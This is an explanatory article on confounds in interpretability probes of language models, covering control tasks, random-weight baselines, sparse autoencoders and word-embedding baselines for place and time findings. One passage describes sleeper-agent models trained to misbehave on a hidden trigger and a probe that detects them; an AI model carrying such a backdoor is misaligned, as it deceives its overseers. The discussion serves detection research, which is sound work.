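# Confounds in interpretability analyses of AI models' internal activity during tasks

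## What a probe measures, and how other variables get into it

Large language models are neural networks that turn text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and compute the next piece of text from the last of them. Interpretability researchers often record the numbers in between while a model performs a task, and conclude from them something about the model's state, such as that it is reasoning in a certain way or is about to state a falsehood. This conclusion can be wrong even when every measurement is right, because some other property of the text or the task may produce the same reading. Such a property is called a confound if it varies together with the property of interest in the data and could produce the result by itself.

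Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has distinct internal states for deduction (deriving what must follow from given premises), induction (generalizing from observed cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation of some evidence). They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. A simple classifier using only the model's internal activations identified the reasoning type correctly every time. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* concludes that, despite this perfect accuracy, the classifier was detecting task format rather than the type of reasoning.

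### Activations, probes and scores

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state. In Qwen3-14B it has 5,120 entries, and every token has 41 such vectors, one at the input and one after each of the 40 layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one step, leaving out some rescaling, as:

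activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The activation after layer 32 is the token's input vector plus the outputs of 32 attention modules and 32 MLPs. The sum doesn't keep these contributions separate, so any information the model has about a question's layout, length or subject is in the same 5,120 numbers as anything it has computed about the question's logic.

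Most studies represent a text's many tokens with a single vector. Sahoo and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the prompt. Their prompt template always ends in the same fixed line, so any information there that separates the three classes must have come from earlier tokens through attention. This fits their finding that accuracy is near chance in the early layers and reaches 100% only at layer 32. The usual alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations over all tokens. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used mean pooling and repeated part of the work on the last token as a check. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so thirty tokens of boilerplate together count for more than the one word that a question depends on.

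A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property, the target, from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, which gives a score w·h + b. Logistic regression is the standard way to find the weights. A cruder method requires no fitting. If the target is whether a question is deductive, for example, researchers subtract the average activation on the other questions from the average on deductive ones. This gives a difference-of-means direction, and a new question's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction. Researchers judge both kinds of probe by decodability, which is how well the score predicts the target on questions not used to build the probe.

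Many studies report decodability as AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three deductive questions score 5, 3 and 2, and three other questions score 4, 1 and 0. The deductive question scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Scoring at chance would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them.

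### Why a perfect score does not identify the target

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken good probe performance to mean that the representation is of high quality, or that information in it is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms precisely. He also gives a stricter interpretation, in which training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between activation and property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information does not depend on what connects the two.

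In an example from Klein, the target T is 1 when a question calls for deduction and 0 otherwise. A nuisance variable is a property other than the target that can change the activations or the probe's score. Here, the nuisance variable N is 1 when the prompt contains a background passage and 0 otherwise. The example compares two scores, one equal to T and the other equal to T + 0.5N.

| Question | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
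|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive, with passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Deductive, no passage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other, with passage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Other, no passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores give every deductive question at least 1 and every other question at most 0.5, so both rank all deductive questions above all others and have an AUROC of 1. Putting a passage in front of an inductive question, without changing the reasoning it needs, leaves T at 0 but raises T + 0.5N to 0.5, half as much as changing the reasoning type from inductive to deductive would.

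Any weight on N strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result. At a weight of 1, the two middle rows tie and the AUROC drops, but only if the test data contain questions from those rows. If every deductive question comes with a passage and no other question does, the middle rows are empty, and a score based on N alone also reaches an AUROC of 1.

In the questions that Sahoo and colleagues used, the dataset of origin matches the reasoning type exactly. All the deductive questions come from LogiQA, for example, and no other questions do. When the researchers trained a second probe to identify the dataset instead of the reasoning type, it was also right every time, as it had to be, because the two sets of labels agree on every question. They also ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the labels thousands of times to see how often chance does as well, and got p < 0.0002. This rules out chance,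 but a significance test can't show whether the probe detected a difference in reasoning or in format.

### Where nuisance variables come from

The most obvious confounds are in the input. αNLI questions offer two answers, and the others offer four. LogiQA questions come with a passage of context, while ARC prompts omit the context where it only overlaps with the question. Vocabulary and length also differ. All of these differences vary with the dataset a question comes from, as do any that nobody has listed. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped the two-option questions, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation.

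How well a surface feature predicts a label can vary between datasets. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 prompts that researchers use to study evaluation awareness, in which a model internally registers that it is being tested. A classifier given only the words in each prompt, and no activations, recovered the test-or-deployment label with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. On a set of harmful and harmless instructions, the word classifier did equally well, but length alone reached 0.799. Length can also confound comparisons of what models write. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the written reasoning of models trained to think at length with that of ordinary models. Because a longer text has more room for self-correction or hypothesis testing, the paper also compares responses of similar length. The gap between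 the two kinds of model was smaller in these comparisons, mostly among the shortest responses, but for language models it remained in the other four of the five length groups, so length explained only part of it.

A question's difficulty depends on the problem it poses, not on its wording. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the LogiQA questions correctly, compared with 93.6% for ARC and 91.2% for αNLI. LogiQA supplied the deductive questions, which accounted for 67 of the model's 105 wrong answers. A direction that tracked only whether the model was about to answer incorrectly would therefore look like a weak detector of deduction. For their geometric analysis, Sahoo and colleagues kept only the questions the model got right. This removes the failures, but the remaining questions still differ in difficulty.

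Other nuisance variables arise while the model processes the text. One is the activation norm, the length of the activation vector. Since w·h equals the norm of w times the norm of h times the cosine of the angle between them, doubling an activation doubles its projection without changing its direction. Klein's probes first standardize each entry of the activation on the training data, which is common practice. This fixes the average scale but doesn't remove differences in scale between texts. Output confidence, the probability the model gives to the tokens it produces, is another candidate, because a model may be less confident on one kind of question. Token position is also a candidate, because the last token of a long prompt comes later in the sequence than the last token of a short one, even when the two tokens are the same word.

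The remaining nuisance variables are choices made by the experimenter. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness from 36 pairs of prompt wordings wrapped around identical task text, and compared them by cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.3749, and this changed little, to 0.3520, when Noël read the last token instead of the pooled average. Noël also tested decisions that papers tend not to report, by writing twelve versions of one pipeline that were all consistent with the same published description. The versions differed in such things as which layers were included, which tokens were dropped before pooling and how line breaks were encoded. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the final score, the largest single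 share and more than ten times that of the models under study.

This kind of measurement choice is usually the same for every item, so it cannot correlate with the label as the number of answer options does. It matters when researchers compare scores between models or papers, or when they try several settings and report the best. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, picked layer 32 as the best of 41. At 100% accuracy the selection hardly matters, but it could account for most of the effect when a score is only slightly above chance.

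### Confounders and mediators

Given such a list, the natural impulse is to adjust for everything on it. That can go wrong. Two short causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "influences", show how:

- reasoning type ← dataset of origin → prompt format → activation
- reasoning type → length of the written solution → activation

The dataset of origin is a confounder. It determines both the reasoning type and the format, so the two are correlated although neither influences the other. Holding the dataset constant removes this spurious correlation. Solution length is a mediator, a variable through which the target, reasoning type, affects the activation. Deduction takes more steps, so the model writes a longer solution, which changes the activation read at the end.

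Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of an effect that passes through it. Suppose deductive solutions run 100 tokens longer on average, each extra token adds 0.01 to some entry of the activation, and deduction adds a further 0.3 directly. Deduction then shifts that entry by 1.3 in total, but by only 0.3 among solutions of equal length. If the direct part were zero, a probe on the length-adjusted activations would perform at chance, even though reasoning type had caused the entire difference in the original activations.

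Correlations alone cannot show which diagram is right, because both diagrams can produce the same correlations. Choosing between them requires knowing how researchers collected the data and in what order things happen. Difficulty is hard to classify. It is a confounder if the LogiQA questions are hard because of how their writers composed them, but a mediator if deduction itself is hard for the model. If it is a mediator, correcting for it discards part of the finding.

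One of the variables Sahoo and colleagues removed from the activations was the length of the model's response, but they read those activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Response length is therefore a later effect, not a confounder or a mediator. Removing whatever in the activations predicts it may remove some of the state that led the model to write at length, and that state might include the reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have removed real signal, but the reason they give is that they also removed the dataset of origin, which can explain nearly all the variance in the activations.

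### Presence, target and use

The claim that a model's activations show deductive reasoning can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It may mean only that the activations contain enough information to tell deductive questions from others. Probes are suited to testing this, provided a control, such as a task with random labels, rules out the possibility that the probe has merely memorized its examples. Barez and colleagues consider this an appropriate use of probing, but warn that low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

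A stronger claim is that the information concerns the target and not a correlate. Klein calls the relevant evidence "discriminant", a term from psychological testing. With the target held fixed, the score should not depend on the nuisance. Held-out accuracy does not show this, so researchers have to compare the probe with simpler predictors, adjust for the nuisance, or find or make cases in which the target and nuisance do not vary together.

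The third claim is that the model uses the information. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's success is evidence about the activations, not about what later layers do with them. He describes experiments with mixed results. In one, researchers used a probe for grammatical number to alter a language model's activations, and the model's subject–verb agreement improved. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read very well, and the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses about causes, which they must then test with interventions.

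Showing that a model uses a direction also doesn't show that the direction encodes the target variable. Pushing activations along a direction that encodes answer format, for example, might well change the model's output even if that direction had nothing to do with deduction.

Some uses of a probe don't require all three. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. A difference-of-means direction, built from question-and-answer pairs about whether the model was doing something dangerous, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. That may be enough for someone who only wants an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues also accept a probe that detects only a correlate, provided the correlation holds in the cases where the probe will be used, and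 they recommend testing this on data unlike the training set.

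## Control labels and untrained models

A high probe score is not enough evidence for even the modest claim that a model's activations contain information about a property. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may have learned the task from those examples and relied little on information from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this by training the same probe on meaningless labels and seeing how well it learns them. Later controls, including some from 2026, adapt this idea.

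### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers instead of attention. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. To build the control task, they took every distinct word in the corpus and drew one tag for it at random, roughly in proportion to how often the real tags occur. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it would then count as an adverb in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these new labels, tested it on held-out sentences and computed:

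selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Testing a probe on held-out sentences alone doesn't reveal this kind of memorization, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. A probe that recognizes a word from its activation and has memorized a tag for it will do well on both sets. On the control task, memorization is the only way to do better than guessing, so the probe's accuracy can't exceed the share of test words it saw in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

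A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer probe, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, did only slightly better on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the random ones (92.8%), which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task gave each word an arbitrary rule (attach to itself, to the first word or to the last). The multilayer probe scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real one.

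Shrinking the multilayer tagging probe from 1,000 hidden units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6, and the probe still reached 97.2% accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most common way to constrain probes, but it left selectivity at 4.1.

Selectivity reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. Like earlier studies, Hewitt and Liang found slightly better tagging from the first layer than from the second, with linear probe accuracies of 97.2% and 96.6%. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Their explanation is that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that knowing the word helps greatly in guessing its tag. They also passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network. Tagging accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the trained second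 layer, but selectivity was only 20.6.

### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. As an alternative to a separate probe, they trained a short prefix of vectors that makes the language model GPT-2 output the tag as its next token. They compared this method with linear and multilayer probes, both on the trained model and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

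| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model. But on the random model it barely beats a classifier that always answers with the most frequent tag (12.58%), which suggests that prompting learns very little of the task by itself. Li and colleagues attribute this conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot encode random labels, so control accuracy must come from the probe alone. Under that assumption, control accuracy should be the same whichever model supplies the activations, but it fell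 by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the multilayer probe and 13 for the linear probe when the random model replaced the trained one.

The objection is much stronger for prompting than for linear probes. Prompting works through the model's own layers, so it can do little when those layers are random, whereas the linear probe kept almost three quarters of its control accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network had the highest control accuracy (75.7%, against 71.2% and 65.2% for the trained layers). They had kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomized only what came after them, while Li and colleagues reset everything. Both results make sense if control accuracy measures how easily a given probe can identify words from given activations. Selectivity can then rank ordinary probes on the same activations, but a difference in selectivity between two models or layers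 may come from the activations as much as from the probe, since, as Hewitt and Liang said, the two produce accuracy jointly.

Two alternatives from 2020 drop the random labels. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the fact that a model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does. They therefore ask how much is lost when a control function c replaces the activations R with something simpler, such as one static embedding per word:

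gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here I is mutual information and T is the target. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, since a weak probe underestimates the information. The gain depends on the choice of c and still includes any confound that c discards.

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning the task. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. They divide the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S. The sender transmits the first block without any probe, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and its predictions shorten the code for the next block. With K possible labels, the total is:

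L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1), for i = 1 to S−1

where pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. With 45 tags, the first 100 labels cost 549 bits. If the probe has then learned enough to give each correct tag in the next block a probability of one half, that block costs only 100 bits. On random word labels the probe has learned nothing about words it hasn't yet seen, so new words remain expensive. Two tasks can thus end at similar accuracy and differ greatly in description length. A confound that is easy to read, however, also gives a short code, because a probe needs very few examples to learn the labels from it.

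### Untrained models as a baseline

Researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the model with an untrained one. If the analysis gives the same result, training cannot be the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports results from running 300 film-review sentences through BERT, a transformer for text analysis, with fully random weights. Activity at many places in the network correlated with sentiment, though these correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. This is possible because a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so the average over a sentence retains some information about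 which words it contains.

The most discussed recent case involves sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction has a coefficient, called a latent, which is zero on most tokens. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. To test this at scale, they have a language model explain a latent from the texts where it is most active, then check how well a language model can use that explanation to recognize where the latent is active.

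Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models at the start of training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in some cases keeping the trained word embeddings. As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. In the largest model, the AUROC of the explanations was similar for the trained and randomized versions, and near chance only for the noise control. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores separated trained from random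 one-layer transformers.

The examples show how a random model can score well. At layer 20 of a fully randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was most active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The generated explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained model, while latents in the randomized models stayed specific to one or a few tokens. They conclude that the aggregate scores don't capture this difference, and note that sparse autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models.

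*SAEBench* (2025), which describes a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, supports the warning about scores. It notes that statistically significant differences between autoencoder designs have also been hard to find using explanation scores.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and left the language model intact. The partly random autoencoders scored nearly the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). These gaps are small for a method meant to learn those parts, though the interpretability scores come from single runs. On synthetic data with known features, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

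Some scores cannot detect damage to an autoencoder's output directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shuffled these directions, so that each latent was paired with an unrelated one. The autoencoder's scores for explanations and probing stayed within ordinary noise, because they depend only on when each latent is active. Its scores collapsed on three tests that intervene through the output directions, including the fact-editing test.

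Comparing a trained model with a random-weight one tests only whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest of the model shows what word meanings alone can provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting single blocks or using partly trained checkpoints.

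Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized one can reveal a confound but can't rule one out. If a probe does as well on the random model, its result probably comes from the words or layout of the input. If it does better on the trained model, it could still be detecting genre, format or subject instead of the target, since training also improves a model's ability to pick up on these. Sahoo and colleagues found that one probe was detecting task format. It performed near chance in the early layers, so it would very likely have done much worse on a random copy of the model and passed this check despite the confound.

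### Why a confounded probe passes

Random labels can reveal that a probe is memorizing, but they cannot reveal confounds, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to the confound as well as to the target. Suppose the target and a nuisance variable agree on every item, as reasoning type and dataset of origin did in that study. Any probe then predicts both equally well. Subtracting the same control accuracy from each gives the same selectivity, so selectivity cannot distinguish them.

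In this case, a probe that detects format would still have high selectivity. If someone assigned the three reasoning labels at random to the 750 questions, a probe could memorize its training questions but would be right on only about a third of the held-out ones. With 100% accuracy on the real labels, selectivity would be the difference, about 67 points.

A control can address a confound if it preserves the link between the confound and the labels. When the confound is dataset of origin, this means shuffling labels only among questions from the same dataset. In the data of Sahoo and colleagues, every question in a dataset has the same label, so the shuffle changes nothing. The control probe therefore also scores 100%, and selectivity is zero. This is the correct result, because reasoning type can't be separated from origin in these data. The same shuffle is informative when labels vary within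 each level of the confound.

### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a shuffle of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks with 9,120 questions. Each model first solved a question by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), and the researchers saved the activation at every token of the chain. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the activation at the end of this prompt with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

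Linear probes, one for each task, predicted this label on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating an activation's position in the chain.

The origin control gives all activations at one position, say the tenth token of every chain, the same random label, and keeps the overall share of recovering labels. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. If two of four chains recover at the tenth token, two of the four still do after the shuffle, though perhaps not the same two. Mean AUROC over the 25 tasks was:

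| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position (origin control) | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control more closely resembles Hewitt and Liang's task, with positions in place of words. Its AUROC of about 0.6 means that the probes could recognize positions to some extent and memorize labels for them. Mean selectivity against this control was 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen, so such memorization cannot fully explain the probes' performance. The control is less suited to ruling out a real effect of position, because a linear probe may learn a gradual decline along the chain more easily than hundreds of unrelated labels.

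The within-position control retains the real decline, and probes trained on it did only slightly better than chance. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 and 0.263. Position therefore accounts for little of the result. The weakest case was Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.524 and selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control.

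Question difficulty remains a possible explanation, because the shuffle also randomizes which questions recover. Suppose half the questions in a task are easy and half are hard, and that at every position 60% of activations recover on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.77 on the real labels and 0.5 on the shuffled ones, for a selectivity of 0.27. That is about the size Mehrafarin and Konstas report, although this probe could not tell apart any two activations from the same chain. Testing on new questions doesn't remove the problem, since they also differ in difficulty. Mehrafarin and Konstas do find no significant correlation between probe AUROC and the model's accuracy, but they compare whole tasks, not the questions within one.

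Another of their experiments holds the question constant, so question difficulty can't explain the results. They turned the activation at the end of LLaMA's direct prompt towards the average recovering activation from that question's own chain, and mean accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. Turning it towards the average failed activation from the same chain lowered accuracy to 9%. But each question had its own directions, and when the researchers averaged these over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. A probe has only one direction for the whole task, so this experiment doesn't establish what the probe detects. Shuffling labels among the activations within each chain would test that more directly, because it would preserve each question's success rate.

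## Word-statistics baselines for place, time, pain and emotion

Untrained models show how accurate a probe can be when it relies on word identity, but not when it relies on word meaning. Researchers can test the effect of word meaning with static embeddings. An algorithm uses a large body of text to compute one vector for each word, which stays the same in every sentence. Words used in similar contexts, such as "funeral" and "grief", get similar vectors.

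In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied this comparison to four published findings. In each case, researchers had decoded a property from a language model's activations: where a place is, when a historical figure died, whether a sentence describes pain, or which emotion a character feels. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static embeddings and kept the same kind of probe, data-splitting method and metrics. He represented each name, sentence or story by the plain average of its 300-dimensional word vectors, using three standard collections (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText).

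This average is a crude summary of a text because it ignores word order and uses the same vector for "sharp" in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Language models learn from far more text and also learn how a word's associations change with context. The score of the averaged vectors is therefore a lower bound on what word associations can support. If the averaged vectors match a language model on a test, that test did not require processing context. If the language model does better, the difference may come from richer word associations or from something else, such as an internal map.

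### Coordinates and years of death

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations that reflect the real world. They concluded that the evidence favoured coherent representations. They had collected six datasets of names, and Barenholtz reanalysed two of them, with 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open-weight models, and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. With activations A, true values Y and weights W, it minimizes:

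‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Perfect predictions give 1 and always guessing the mean gives 0. Predictions worse than the mean give a negative value.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported an R² of 0.88 on coordinates and 0.79 on year of death for their smallest model, Llama-2-7B, and 0.91 and 0.84 for their largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Barenholtz reproduced the 7B results almost exactly (0.87 and 0.78). On the same split, averaged static embeddings reached 0.50–0.59 on coordinates and 0.42–0.57 on year of death. The words in a name therefore predict about half of the variance without a language model.

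To see what information the probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of place names in a particular geographic direction. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Some of these similarities correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words is itself a coordinate.

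The language models have a large advantage over this baseline, and most of it must come from processing in their layers. Llama-2-7B represents each name with 4,096 numbers and the static embeddings use only 300, but reducing the activations to 300 dimensions barely lowers the scores (0.86 and 0.87 on latitude and longitude, 0.76 on year of death). The model also has to combine the several tokens that most names span, but when Barenholtz averaged its own input vectors over all the tokens of a name, R² was only 0.52–0.60.

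### Countries, centuries and the group-mean oracle

Gurnee and Tegmark described how their probe might succeed even if the model contained no map. If the model had a separate feature for membership in each country, the probe could give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, which would place every town at the centre of its country. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

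To measure how much country membership could explain, Barenholtz built an oracle that uses each place's true country and guesses the average coordinates of the training places there. This can score very well. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 48, 50 and 52, and another has towns at −2, 0 and 2. Guessing 50 for every town in the first country and 0 for every town in the second gives an R² of 0.996, because nearly all the variance lies between the countries. The guesses don't distinguish northern towns from southern ones within a country.

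On the real data, the country oracle reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B. A list of countries with one pair of coordinates each would therefore get a higher R² than the language model. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

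He measured the ordering of places within countries separately by subtracting each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values and correlating what remained. The oracle scores 0 on this measure. For latitude and longitude, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 and 0.23, Pythia-2.8B 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. The language models' lead over GloVe is statistically reliable, but it adds little to R².

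These correlations probably underestimate what the activations contain, since the probe was fitted to the whole world, where differences between countries dominate. Barenholtz trained a new probe after removing country membership from Llama-2-7B's activations, and it ordered places within countries much better, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Gurnee and Tegmark's United States dataset, which Barenholtz did not reanalyse, also suggests that the activations contain information about location within a country. A probe on Llama-2-7B's activations reached an R² of 0.80 on its 29,997 places, though state membership could explain part of this, as country membership could for the world dataset.

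For the historical figures, the oracle uses the true century of death and reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding, since 99.6% of the variance lies between centuries. Barenholtz concludes that a gain in R² is a gain in placing people in the right century. This is correct, but it doesn't count against a timeline in the model, because over a span of nearly 2,800 years any improvement in R² must come almost entirely from differences between centuries, whether the model has a rough continuous timeline or a list of separate eras. The median error was 95 years for Llama-2-7B and 175 for GloVe, so even the language model was often off by about a century. The correlation within centuries is more informative, and it did not exceed 0.12 for any representation in this comparison.

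### Holding out whole regions and periods

A random split puts other places from the same country in the training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld one country at a time. They measured the proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probe tended to put the missing country in the correct direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and the probe has memorized how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They noted that a hierarchy of membership features that do not follow national borders could still explain the result.

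When Barenholtz withheld whole continents from training, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This test is severe because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate far to the west of its training data, and it could fail even if the model had a good map in its own coordinates.

Withholding a century from the probe's training made almost no difference in the original study, where the 70B model's proximity error went from 0.115 to 0.119. A probe that only added up separate century features should have failed, because it would have had no weight for the missing century. But static embeddings can also predict dates in a withheld period. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and withheld each in turn. For the three middle periods, which together run from 1151 to 1814, GloVe's median error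 was 156–183 years, about the same as its 174 on random splits of all the figures. Llama-2-7B's was 97–133 years, compared with 101 on random splits. Neighbouring eras share vocabulary, so word associations can be enough to pass this test. The language models did do better across all five periods together, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, while every static representation was below zero.

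### Vectors for entities, and what a match implies

Averaged word vectors can't tell two towns called Springfield apart, and they turn "Carl Sagan" into the average of everyone called Carl and everyone called Sagan. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which assigns one static vector to each word and each Wikipedia article. Article vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all representations on those items only. R² and within-country correlations are for latitude and longitude.

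| Representation | Places: R² | Places: within-country r | Places: median error | Figures: R² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
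| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B in R² on year of death. So fixed associations are enough to achieve most of the published accuracy, provided the correct entity is known.

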